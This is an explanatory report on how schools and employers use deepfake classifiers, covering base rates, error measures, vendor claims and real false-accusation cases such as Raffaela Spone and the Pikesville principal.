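# Base rates and false accusations when schools and workplaces use deepfake classifiers

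## What deepfake classifiers report and where schools and employers use them

A deepfake is a photograph, video, audio clip or live call that artificial intelligence has produced or altered to show a person or event falsely. A deepfake classifier is software that estimates how likely a recording is to be a deepfake. Schools and employers encounter deepfakes when, for example, students make sexual images of classmates, someone clones a principal's voice, or a job applicant appears with another person's face in a video interview. Vendors sell classifiers for these situations, and a classifier's output can become the first evidence against an innocent person.

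Suppose an applicant for a remote job joins a video interview from a badly lit room over a weak connection. Within seconds, the employer's detection program labels him "Manipulated" in a panel that only the interviewer can see. She runs the scan again and gets the same label. She tells him the call has a technical problem, promises to follow up, and hangs up. The result goes to human resources. The applicant may be an impostor, or he may be a real person with a poor camera who has lost the interview and is now on file as a suspected fraud without having been told.

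In *User Guide*, Essig gives interviewers instructions for when RealMeeting, Reality Defender's add-on for Microsoft Teams, flags a participant as a possible deepfake. The host should rescan once, to rule out trouble with lighting, camera or network, and then avoid sensitive subjects. If the meeting concerns hiring, the host should end it or remove the participant, and the guide suggests giving a technical issue as the excuse. Security or HR staff receive the result automatically.

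### What counts as a deepfake

Four kinds of deepfake matter for schools and workplaces. A face swap puts one person's face into an existing picture or video of someone else. At Westfield High School in New Jersey, a student did this to at least 30 girls, using pornographic images, according to EdTech Magazine's *Deepfakes in Education* (2026). A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. In January 2024, a clip spread online that seemed to catch the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, making racist and antisemitic remarks; a disgruntled employee had made it with voice-cloning software, according to CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025). A fully generated image or video has no original behind it. In live impersonation, software changes someone's face or voice during a call.

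The hard cases are real recordings that an AI tool has processed before anyone judges them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes a sensible rule that a file counts as synthetic for a given question only if a generative step materially changed the thing in question. For example, if a phone's software brightens a video of a fight in a school corridor, the video is still genuine for a dispute over who threw the first punch, but it would not be if the software had redrawn one of the faces. A genuine recording, then, shows a real event or person and has not been synthesised in any way that matters to the dispute.

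Commercial classifiers share no common rule for what to flag. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested five detectors on 15 authentic news photographs that AI tools had retouched by improving the light and blurring the background. Hive and Sightengine labelled 27% of the retouched photographs AI-generated, while ScamAI labelled 93% AI-generated. ScamAI's co-founder told the auditors that this was intended, because any AI filter leaves a trace and the company counts that trace as manipulation. A flag can therefore fit the maker's definition and still mislead a principal or HR officer who wants to know whether an image was fabricated.

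### From a file to a score, and from a score to a flag

A classifier is a statistical model trained on recordings labelled genuine or fake. It responds to traces left by the generating software, such as odd patterns in the visual noise, blending errors at the edge of a swapped face, or speech that is too evenly paced. Its output measures how closely a file resembles the fakes the model was trained and calibrated on. Jia and colleagues stress that this output cannot establish who made the file, whether anyone gave permission, or whether what it depicts is true.

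Commercial products usually combine several models. Reality Defender's *Understanding your Results* describes two for audio, five for images and four for video. Each model produces its own score, and the system merges the scores into a weighted average between 0 and 100%. The weights vary with the material. For example, one of the two audio models counts for more when the sound quality is high. Suppose one model scores a voice message at 90% and the other at 40%. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the final score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75%. With equal weights, it is 65%. A customer who acts only on scores above 70% would treat the message as a suspected fake in the first case but not in the second, although each model's score is the same in both.

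That cut-off is the threshold, and a score above it produces a flag, the output "probably fake". Institutions often do not choose a threshold, because the product supplies a rating in words along with the number. Reality Defender sorts results into Minimal, Low, Moderate and High, and advises customers to treat High as "likely synthetic" and to seek a second check. Blachez and colleagues needed a yes or no from each detector, so they counted any score of 50% or more as AI-generated, as most people probably would.

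A score of 75% may not mean a three-in-four chance that the recording is fake. Reality Defender's scale covers both the likelihood of manipulation and the amount of generated content, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the whole file is fake. CJR describes a similar problem with a detector that rates a photograph "70 percent human". Users cannot tell from the number which parts of the picture someone altered, or whether the alteration changed the picture's meaning. Even a score intended as a probability is valid only for recordings like those used to calibrate it.

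People ignored these cautions during the 2026 Iran war, when the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours of his death. Users ran it through Hive, which gave a 96.9% likelihood of AI generation, and circulated the result as proof that he was dead. Comparison with other footage of the café confirmed that the video was authentic, though someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that blurred the background. Such edits are common, and Reality Defender lists heavy compression, filtering, upscaling and AI-assisted editing among the reasons content may test as manipulated. A clip that students have passed around on their phones may well have been through at least one of these.

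### The four outcomes

Each recording is either fake or genuine, and the classifier either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented set of 100 recordings, 20 of them fake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 18 (fakes caught) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Genuine | 4 (false positives) | 76 (correctly passed) | 80 |
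| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate, is the share of fakes that the classifier flags. In the table it is 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine recordings that the classifier flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. People often mistake this for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 4 of 22, or about 18%. The share of flags that are wrong rises steeply as fakes become rarer.

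Accuracy is the share of all recordings that the classifier gets right, (18 + 76) / 100, or 94%. Advertisements favour this figure, but it is the least useful of the three for an accused person because it combines both kinds of error and depends on how many fakes were in the test. A program that never flagged anything would score 80% on this set, and 99% if only one of the hundred recordings were fake.

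Published error rates also depend on which class a paper calls "positive". Here a positive is a flag, so a false positive is a genuine recording flagged as fake. Some papers instead count "authentic" as the positive class, which swaps the names of the two errors. This is a natural choice in work on voice log-ins, where the system's job is to accept the real speaker. Under that convention, the classifier in the table would have a "true positive rate" of 95% (76 of 80 genuine recordings accepted) and a "false positive rate" of 10% (2 of 20 fakes accepted). A reader who missed the convention would think the risk to innocent people was twice as high as it is. With other numbers, the same mistake could hide most of that risk.

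### Three uses and the products sold for them

Screening means testing many files, messages or callers with no prior suspicion of any one of them. It costs little. Reality Defender's *Investigate suspicious audio, video + images in your browser* offers 1,000 scans a month for $399, about 40 cents a file, and its *Making Deepfake Detection Accessible* advertises bulk uploads and a dashboard of flagged files. An office could run every video that employees attach to complaints, or every image in a year's disciplinary files, through a classifier without hiring anyone.

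In targeted testing, an investigator tests a single recording after a dispute has arisen over whether it is real or fake. Reality Defender sells the same web application for this purpose. It returns a result of Authentic, Suspicious or Manipulated, though some files yield no result. The company states that the judgment stays with the customer's analyst, who should weigh the result alongside the source, the context and the chain of custody (the record of who has held the file). In the Pikesville case, the police called in two forensic experts and FBI consultants.

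Live checks test a caller or job applicant during the conversation. Vendors were most active in this area in 2025 and 2026. Pindrop, a voice-security company, put its meeting monitor on Zoom's app marketplace in September 2025. *New Pindrop Pulse App for Zoom Meetings Helps Defend Against AI Deepfakes* (Shahbuddin, 2025) describes continuous analysis of sound and picture with alerts to the host. A rival, GetReal Security, extended its product to Teams and Webex and offered it free for hiring until the end of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *GetReal Security broadens its real time deepfake umbrella to Teams and Webex*. GetReal Security (2026) added continuous identity verification in May 2026. In June, Zoom (2026) announced deepfake detection in job interviews through BrightHire, a hiring company it owns, in early access for customers who subscribe to both.

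Zoom says customers can run its detection automatically in every interview. A live check used this way is screening, because the employer has no reason to suspect most of the people it tests. Checking only a caller who already seems suspicious is closer to a targeted test. CX Today's *Deepfakes Are Entering the Talent Pool, Putting Customer Trust at Risk* quotes an interviewer named Rebholz, whose caller had a blurry, plastic-looking face and visual artifacts that seemed to flicker in and out. Rebholz was 95% sure the caller was a deepfake but worried about denying a real person a job, so he continued the interview and then sent out clips from the video.

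The live products leave less room for that hesitation than the file-testing tools do. GetReal's system can eject a participant automatically. Pindrop's adds its findings to the candidate's record, where the next recruiter may see them. Jia and colleagues argue that action should be proportionate to the evidence, and that a detector score may be enough to prioritise a review but is "far too weak for a public accusation". Ending an interview may harm an applicant as much as a public accusation would.

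### What the makers claim

Pindrop's *Video conferencing security when you need it most* has the most detailed claims: a 99% detection rate for fakes from voice generators the company knows, over 90% for those from generators new to it, and a false positive rate below 1%. Pindrop is right to report these rates separately, which most vendors do not do. But it measured them on its own collection of 20 million audio samples, which outsiders cannot inspect. The product also analyses faces, but the page has no matching figures for video.

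Pindrop also cites a test by the American broadcaster NPR in which Pindrop's detector correctly classified 81 of 84 audio samples, an accuracy of 96.4%. That figure doesn't show how often the detector flags genuine audio as fake, which is what an applicant would most want to know. If half the samples were genuine, the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all three errors were on fakes, to about 7% (3 of 42), if all three were on genuine samples.

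The makers of image detectors mostly advertise accuracy alone. AI or Not claims 98.9%, from its own evaluation on a public academic data set. ScamAI claims 95.3% and notes that results vary by type of media and method of attack. Neither Zoom's announcement nor Reality Defender's guide to its results includes error rates. Some independent measurements show much worse performance, as a later section details.

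### How far schools have adopted them

There is little evidence that schools use deepfake classifiers. The purchasing consortium ThinkEDU lists an *X-PHY Deepfake Detector 1-Year Subscription*, which shows only that a detector is on sale to education buyers. The listing's description focuses on fakes from generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators that newer methods have largely displaced.

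GoGuardian's filter blocks nude images on school devices whether they are real or fake, so it does not judge authenticity. Jennifer Duer, an executive at its competitor Lightspeed Systems, told EdTech Magazine that some deepfake detectors reach a benchmark "in the 90%" but that schools cannot fully rely on them. In the same article, a GoGuardian director said that schools usually have no specific deepfake policy. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports survey data from Education Week's research center showing that many educators don't know much about the risk.

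Google offers schools a different kind of check. *New security and AI detection features for Google Workspace for Education* (Kirtikar, 2026) describes how schools can upload an image or video to the Gemini app and ask whether AI made it. The app looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's generators embed, so it can miss fakes made with another company's software. Watermark detectors can also raise false alarms. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google then updated the tool.

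The evidence on employers' use of classifiers consists mainly of product launches, which don't show how many interviews employers scan. Accusations can also arise without a classifier. HCAMag's *Teacher says IDEA Public Schools fired him over ‘deepfake AI’ claim* (2026), which mentions no classifier, reports that a Texas teacher sued the charter network in August 2026, alleging that administrators built a false disciplinary record around his supposed use of "deepfake AI" and fired him. According to the teacher, IDEA's own audit of his keystrokes and network traffic confirmed that he had visited no AI image sites. No court has ruled on the complaint.

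## Who is accused when the classifier is wrong

A false accusation occurs when an institution treats a particular person as having done something they did not do. An HR department that lists a real applicant as a suspected fraud has accused him, even if he never hears of it.

Both kinds of classifier error can lead to a false accusation, but they harm different people. Suppose an employee sends HR a phone video of a supervisor insulting a colleague. If the video is genuine and the classifier flags it, the employee looks like a forger, and the supervisor may escape discipline for insults he did make. If the video is fake and the classifier misses it, the supervisor has to defend himself over something he never said, and the forger looks like an honest witness.

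A live call has no separate submitter, so a false positive makes the real caller look like an impostor. If a false negative lets an impostor through, the person whose face or voice the impostor copied may later have to explain an instruction, such as a change of bank details, that colleagues are sure came from them.

| Error | Person wrongly accused | Accusation | Who may escape blame |
|---|---|---|---|
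| False positive on a file | The submitter | Fabricating evidence | The person depicted, for something they did |
| False positive on a live call | The caller | Being an impostor | Nobody |
| False negative on a file | The person depicted | Whatever the fake shows | The maker of the fake |
| False negative on a live call | The person whose face or voice the impostor copied | Whatever the impostor said or did | The impostor |

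The table covers only files that incriminate the person they depict, but a file can also clear that person. A student accused of joining a fight might submit a video of himself on a bus at the time. If the classifier wrongly flags the video, he loses his alibi and is also accused of forging it. If the video is fake and the classifier passes it, the school may suspect another student, or suspect the witness who named him of lying. Who is at risk of a false accusation depends on what the recording shows and who submitted it, and the classifier has no information about either.

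### From a flag to an accusation

Anyone who concludes from a flag that a person forged a recording is relying on four claims:

1. The classifier flagged this file.
2. The file is synthetic in a way that matters to the dispute.
3. This person made it.
4. This person meant to deceive.

Even the claim that the classifier flagged the submitted file can be wrong. The employee with the supervisor video may have emailed HR the original, while an assistant tested a group-chat copy that the messaging app had compressed. In that case, the classifier flagged the copy, and nobody has tested the file that the employee submitted.

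If the assistant did test the right file, it may still be genuine, as Netanyahu's café video was.

The person who submits a deepfake can also be someone who didn't make it. For example, a 15-year-old might find a nude picture of herself going round her class and take a copy to the deputy head. The picture is a face swap and the classifier correctly flags it, but the girl who submitted it is the victim. Someone who forwards a clip from a friend may likewise be passing on a deepfake they didn't make.

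Finally, people make synthetic files without meaning to mislead anyone. An employee whose video is too dark to follow might try to help by running it through an AI enhancer, which fills in the faces with plausible detail that the camera never recorded. If the dispute is about who was in the room, that file counts as synthetic.

The probability that an accusation is true is the product of the probabilities of the claims it rests on, each calculated assuming the earlier claims are true. Suppose an office always tests the right file, 80% of its flags fall on synthetic files, the submitter made the file in 70% of those cases, and 90% of those submitters meant to deceive. The probability that the accusation is true is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. An office that accused the submitter after every flag would be wrong about half the time, even though 80% of its flags were correct. A classifier that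 never flagged a genuine file would raise the probability only to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The numbers are invented, but the limit is real because a better classifier improves only the first of the three factors.

### Raffaela Spone and the video that police called fake

The best-documented case of a false claim of fakery began at a cheerleading gym in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. In 2020 Raffaela Spone, whose daughter belonged to the gym, anonymously sent the mothers and coaches of three other girls pictures and videos in which the girls drank, vaped and appeared to be nude. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Raffaella Spone v. Matthew Reiss* (2025), one of the mothers told the police that the material was deepfaked, that all three girls were minors and that her daughter had received messages telling her to kill herself. Officer Matthew Reiss and a detective repeated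 these claims in the sworn statement they used to get a search warrant, and again when they sought charges.

In March 2021 prosecutors charged Spone with three counts of cyber harassment of a child and three of harassment. Days later the district attorney, Matthew Weintraub, said at a press conference that the images were deepfakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (2021) reported the prosecutors' claim that Spone had sent fake images to embarrass the girls and force them off the team, and the story spread worldwide.

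Nobody had used a classifier. Thalen reported in *Case against 'deepfake mom' falls apart after prosecutors backtrack* that Reiss said he had judged the footage by "naked eye". Reiss's sworn statement nonetheless described how software maps a still image of a victim onto an existing video. At the trial he testified that he had no training in spotting deepfakes, according to court transcripts that Gizmodo obtained. The police had never found the original of the best-known clip, which showed a 17-year-old blowing out vapour. They had a phone recording of it playing on what looked like a laptop. A classifier would have been less accurate on such a copy, because the laptop's screen and the phone's compression would have hidden many of the traces it uses.

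Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, argued within days of the press conference that the clip was very unlikely to be synthetic, partly because the vape pen, the girl's hand and the smoke passed in front of her face, which at times left the frame. According to court documents seen by Gizmodo, a teammate told the district attorney's office on the day of the press conference that the video was real. She later swore that she had been in the room when a friend filmed it.

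*Bucks County woman heading to trial for cyber harassment* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021) reported that prosecutors backed away from the deepfake claim at the preliminary hearing on 14 May 2021. Weintraub said only that the original assessment "may not end up being accurate". He kept the cyber harassment charges until the day the trial began, in March 2022, and then dropped them. At the trial, the mother of one of the girls testified that a nude picture of her daughter was authentic. The jury convicted Spone of harassment for the anonymous messages, and she received three years' probation. No court has ruled on whether the vaping video was genuine, but the sworn and expert evidence that has come out since suggests that it was.

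The police had traced the anonymous numbers to Spone's address, and she had sent the messages. Their mistake was to treat proof that she sent the images as evidence that she had made them. For a while, this mistake also cleared the girl in the clip, who told a national television audience that it was not her. The clip showed her vaping, which broke the team's code of conduct, and she could have lost her place on the team. Spone's case therefore had both effects of a false positive, since she was wrongly accused of faking the clip and the girl it showed was wrongly cleared. Reiss judged the clip by eye, and a classifier's flag would have made the same conclusion look better supported.

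The accusation did lasting harm. According to Spone's civil complaint, more than 6,000 articles link her to deepfakes. Her lawyer says she has had death threats, is being treated for post-traumatic stress and can no longer work in her field. These are her side's claims, but nobody disputes that the coverage was extensive. She sued the officers, the district attorney and others, and lost in the district court.

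In March 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in an opinion that does not bind other courts. The court found that Spone had alleged no facts showing that any official swore to something he knew was false or recklessly ignored obvious reasons for doubt. Damage to reputation alone does not violate the federal constitution, so a plaintiff must show both the stigma and the loss of some further right. The court agreed with her that her harassment conviction did not bar a claim over fabricated evidence, so she could ask for permission to plead that claim again.

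Courthouse News' *Cheerleader's mom urges Third Circuit to make police pay for faulty case* (2025) reports that Judge Peter Phipps wanted to see evidence the prosecution had manufactured, as distinct from outside evidence that it had "wrongly believed or given too much weight". An official who sincerely acts on a classifier's false positive has made the second kind of mistake. On this reasoning, someone whom a US public school accuses because of a false positive would struggle to show that the school fabricated evidence.

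### Pikesville High School and the fake that people believed

The cloned voice of the Pikesville principal, Eric Eiswert, did the opposite kind of harm. The clip began to circulate on 17 January 2024, including on a Baltimore crime Instagram account with a very large following. According to Newsday, he seemed to express frustration in it with Black students and their test performance. GZERO Media reported that Eiswert had to leave the school temporarily.

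The police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, on 25 April, more than three months later. Lapin (2024), in *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal as Racist*, reported the allegation that Darien had used the school's network to access OpenAI software. The police believed he was retaliating against Eiswert, who had opened an inquiry into improper payments that Darien made to a coach who was his roommate.

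For those three months, Eiswert was in the same position as someone depicted in a fake that a classifier has missed. The accusation did not depend on a classifier, because people heard the clip and believed it. A correct flag from a classifier in January would have given the school a reason to wait before removing him, and this is the strongest argument for having such software available when a dispute breaks out. But a classifier that missed the fake would have made his position worse. Products such as Reality Defender's label an unflagged file "Authentic", and people would have been less likely to believe him when he said the recording was forged.

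In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to a single misdemeanour of disturbing school operations, accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. The original charges had also included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. In August 2026, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, he pleaded guilty in a separate federal case to sexually exploiting a child, after investigators who took up the deepfake case found evidence of those crimes.

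In January 2025 Eiswert sued Darien and their employer, Baltimore County Public Schools, alleging that the school system had refused to correct the record after an employee faked the clip and had vetted its staff negligently. The Banner had found at least 29 false statements on four job applications that Darien submitted to various employers. The parties settled in autumn 2025 and did not disclose the terms. Eiswert now runs a middle school elsewhere in the county. After Darien's sentencing, Eiswert told Segelbaum and Griffin that one day he had been a respected educator and the next his life had changed for good (*‘Life will never be the same’*, 2025).

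Spone could not show that officials knew the claim against her was false. This was easier for Eiswert, because the police had publicly identified the clip as a forgery by the time he sued. Most people wronged by a classifier's error will be in a position closer to Spone's, with a disputed file and a score, but no one who has confessed or been caught.

### The teacher at IDEA Public Schools

The Texas teacher who sued IDEA Public Schools over a "deepfake AI" accusation does not yet have such a finding in his favour. He filed his complaint on 26 August 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of Texas and represents himself. HCAMag reports only his side.

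He taught biotechnology. He says the trouble began when he found what he took to be an illegal drug where students could reach it, handed it in, and later warned colleagues in a staff chat. He alleges that a principal replied that the matter was closed and deleted his message. He says a new manager then recorded inaccurate observations of his lessons, and administrators built the disciplinary record from unrelated incidents. IDEA dismissed him on 10 December 2025 for "serious misconduct". He argues that this reason was a pretext, since the charter network never sent the state the reports that normally follow such a dismissal. His suit claims retaliation, sex and age discrimination, and a denial of due process over records that he says have damaged his ability to work in his field.

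HCAMag's article mentions neither a classifier nor the recording or image that the teacher supposedly made. His main evidence, an audit of his keystrokes and network traffic, cannot by itself settle whether he made a fake, since he could have used a phone or a computer at home. If the accusation rested on a particular file, IDEA would first have to show that the file was synthetic and then that he made it, and a clean audit would make the second claim harder to support. If there was no file, its absence matters more than the lack of visits to AI sites. The court may still find that IDEA had good grounds.

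### Applicants who never learn of the accusation

Spone, Eiswert and the Texas teacher all knew what their accusers said about them. A job applicant does not know he has been accused if the interviewer blames a technical problem, and he sees no reason to complain because employers often drop candidates.

This skews the public evidence about hiring. Employers can report the impostors they catch or hire by mistake. *AI deepfakes are testing HR's ability to spot fake evidence* (Dunham, 2026), for example, mentions a cybersecurity researcher who got a job by using deepfake video to pose as a fictional candidate. But a genuine applicant whom a classifier mistook for a deepfake cannot report the error, because he does not know it happened. A shortage of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the error is rare. Employers' logs would be much better evidence, if someone checked afterwards whether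 each flagged applicant was real.

### When the person who complains is not believed

False positives may do the most harm to people who record harassment or abuse. These incidents often happen without witnesses, so a recording may be the only evidence besides the accounts of the two people involved.

A hotel cleaner whose manager makes sexual remarks when they are alone might record him with a phone in her apron pocket. The sound is muffled, so she runs it through a noise-reduction app before sending it to HR, whose classifier wrongly flags it as fake. Her complaint has lost its main evidence, and she could lose her job if HR opens a disciplinary case against her for fabricating the recording. The manager, who still supervises her, can point to the flag if she complains again. If another cleaner he supervises comes forward with her own recording, he can claim that it is fake too.

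Her recording was also more likely than most to be wrongly flagged as fake. People who record abuse do it secretly, in bad light or through cloth, and often send the file through several apps before an official receives it. The apps can process the file in ways that classifiers mistake for forgery. An office that tests every complaint recording would therefore tend to concentrate its false positives on the people with the most to lose.

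Tracey Diamond, an American employment lawyer whom Dunham interviewed, says that employees can submit fabricated evidence, and that employees who did misbehave can claim authentic evidence is fabricated. She does not see fabricated evidence often yet. In one recent workplace investigation she encountered falsified messages, but she could not say whether the person had used AI. For a disputed text message, she recommends checking both people's phones for it. The cleaner has no similar check, because the manager's phone recorded nothing.

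Diamond also argues that an American employer that investigates promptly and thoroughly, and reasonably believes its conclusion, should have legal protection even if the conclusion is wrong. This gives employers a reason to investigate well. It also means that a complainant who loses her job after a careful but mistaken inquiry may have no claim against anyone, and that what counts as reasonable reliance on a flag depends on the standard of proof.

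### The liar's dividend

The manager in this example benefits because deepfakes exist, although he has never used one. Some scholars call this the liar's dividend. Once people know that recordings can be faked, a wrongdoer can dismiss a genuine one as fake and expect some people to believe the claim.

Lawyers have already tried to dismiss real footage as fake. Gizmodo describes a defendant in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol whose lawyers suggested that footage of him jumping a barricade with a holstered weapon was a deepfake. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to seven years. Lawyers for Elon Musk cast similar doubt on a well-known 2016 interview in which he praised the safety of his company's self-driving cars, and the judge called the argument "deeply troubling". Both attempts failed, but in each case there was plenty of other evidence. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin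 and colleagues, 2025) uses a database of political deepfakes that also includes genuine images that people had alleged to be deepfakes until journalists or fact-checkers confirmed them. The detectors that Lin and colleagues ran on the collection struggled, so software would not reliably have settled those disputes.

Experiments give a better idea of how large the dividend is. Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* summarises the main set. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran these experiments on more than 15,000 American adults in five online surveys. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the surveys, some participants read a transcript and others watched the video.

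The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to see one of several responses. In most of the surveys, the politician either gave no reply or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician argued, roughly, that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. For participants who had watched the video, the politician called it a deepfake. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one index.

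The table shows how much that index changed, compared with no reply, in the two surveys that included video. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists count an effect of 0.1 as small and 0.2 as medium.

| False claim | Text, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Feb 2021 | Video, Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
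| Blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 survey, about 44% of people who read the scandal and saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw either false claim. When the politician blamed opponents, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among people of the same party and by 0.17 among people of the other party. Falsely calling the story misinformation also worked better than apologising, and at least as well as a plain denial. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain.

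Politicians found it harder to deny true stories backed by video than by text, though the comparison is not perfectly fair. A politician facing a transcript only had to deny the story, while one facing a video had to claim that someone had forged it. Video's advantage may also be weakening. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in early 2021 to 8% in late 2022, and blaming opponents worked against video only in the later survey. The researchers could not tell whether familiarity was the cause, because that survey also came just after an election. Most people have seen far more convincing AI video since then, so the reassuring results for video are probably out of date.

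It is less clear how far this applies to schools and employers. The experiments measured support for a politician, and participants' belief in the scandal did not consistently fall when support rose. Some of the gain in support may have come from voters who thought the story was true but liked that the politician fought back. An investigator has to decide whether the event happened, so an accused manager should not benefit from winning sympathy without creating doubt. But investigators know the people involved and may badly want a valued colleague to be innocent.

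The experiments also left out apparent confirmation from a neutral source, which would make a false denial most persuasive in an office. The fact-check removed the dividend by contradicting the liar, whereas a false positive would support him. A guilty person who knows that a recording is genuine loses little by asking for tests, because he can ignore every result that goes against him. Suppose he submits it to five products, each with a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags it as fake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In practice, detectors tend to make errors on the same files, which lowers the chance for most recordings but means that several products may flag a muffled or heavily processed one. He needs to show HR only one report that supports him, and HR may never learn of the other four.

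## How common fakes are among the recordings tested

When a classifier flags the hotel cleaner's recording, HR also needs to know the base rate, which is how often recordings like hers are fake. If employees almost never forge such recordings, a classifier mistake can be a more likely explanation than a forgery, even if the classifier rarely makes mistakes. Calculating the exact probability with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, requires the base rate.

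The base rate is the share of tested recordings that are fake. Each set of recordings has its own base rate, so one school or company can have several.

### One school, several base rates

Suppose a secondary school receives 20,000 files a year through homework uploads, emails and complaint forms, and ten of them are deepfakes. If the school screens everything, its base rate is 10 in 20,000, or 0.05%. That year, pupils and parents tell the deputy head that 16 files are fake, and they are right about eight. If the school tests only those 16 files, its base rate is 50%, a thousand times higher.

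The difference comes entirely from the choice of files. Eight of the ten fakes (80%) led to a dispute, but only eight of the 19,990 genuine files (0.04%) did, so a fake was about 2,000 times as likely as a genuine file to be disputed. That raises the odds that a file is fake from about 1 to 2,000 among all the year's files to even among the disputed ones.

Smaller choices also affect the base rate. If pupils forward one of the ten fakes 200 times and the school counts every copy, the base rate for the whole year's files rises from 0.05% to about 1%. If the school counts photos that a phone has retouched with AI as fakes, the rate rises much further. A company that interviews applicants from anywhere in the world for remote jobs probably has a higher base rate than one that hires locally and meets applicants in person.

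### What the school surveys measure

The fullest American data are in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024). In the summer of 2024 the centre, a digital-rights group in Washington, surveyed 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18), 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. In the last school year, 40% of students had heard about deepfakes of someone associated with their school, compared with 29% of teachers and 17% of parents. According to *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024), 18% of students had heard of a harmless deepfake, 18% of one that was offensive or damaging but not sexual, and 15% of a sexual one.

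The centre repeated the survey a year later with 1,030 students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 36% of students and 27% of teachers had heard of a deepfake at their school in 2024–25. The figure for parents, which had been lower than that for teachers the year before, was also 27%.

These percentages partly reflect how far news travels, so a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that deepfakes are common. If one boy makes one fake picture and a thousand students hear about it, all of them can truthfully answer yes. In the 2024 survey, 17% of teachers at larger schools had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, compared with 4% at smaller ones. A large school has more students who might make a deepfake and more people to talk about it, so a higher percentage of its teachers would answer yes even if its files were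 no more likely to be fake.

In the 2025 survey, 61% of students who reported many uses of AI in their classes had heard of a deepfake at school, compared with 16% of those who reported few or none. Some schools that use AI more may have more deepfakes, but students who are used to AI are also more likely to recognise a deepfake and know the word for it.

Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, came closer to a count by asking young people whether anyone had made a deepfake nude of them. It surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (Thorn, 2025) reports that 6% of the teenagers said they had been direct victims, and 10% knew a victim personally. In *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (Banerji, 2025), Thorn's head of research, Melissa Stroebel, says the rate works out at one or more victims in every classroom.

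That figure is alarming, but it still implies a tiny base rate for screening. In a school of 1,000 students, 6% is 60 victims. If there were five fake pictures of each, there would be 300 fakes, some of them years old. If each student's phone held 1,000 photographs, the school would have a million to scan. Even if all 300 fakes were on those phones, the base rate would be about 0.03%.

Thorn's figure may be too low, because victims don't always find out. Of the respondents who admitted making deepfake nudes, 27% said they had kept the images to themselves. But only 2% of the sample, about 24 people, admitted making any, so that 27% is only six or seven people. Joke answers from teenagers could also distort such a small percentage. If one respondent in a hundred falsely claimed to have made deepfake nudes as a joke, half of the admissions would be false.

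Surveys of victims also disagree widely. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one third of teens* reports on a George Mason study of 13- to 17-year-olds, and its headline figure is more than five times Thorn's. Sampling error could explain a couple of percentage points of that gap. The rest must come from how the researchers recruited people or what they counted as victimisation, so neither figure can safely be used to estimate how many fakes a school will encounter.

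Educators' impressions are even less reliable. Education Week (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders that September, and 67% believed a deepfake had misled their students, while only 9% said they had been misled themselves. Respondents may have been thinking of a celebrity video or a political clip with no connection to the school. Banerji reported on 4 November 2026 that a newer Education Week survey had found gaps in educators' knowledge, which make such impressions harder to trust but don't show how often deepfakes turn up.

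Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* describes a poll by Teacher Tapp in England, in which 23% of secondary teachers and 3% of primary teachers knew of a pupil at their school who had made a sexual AI image of another pupil. Among secondary teachers, 12% said that pupils had targeted a member of staff. These results look much higher than the American ones, but the country, the year and the question all differ, and here too dozens of colleagues may be reporting the same incident.

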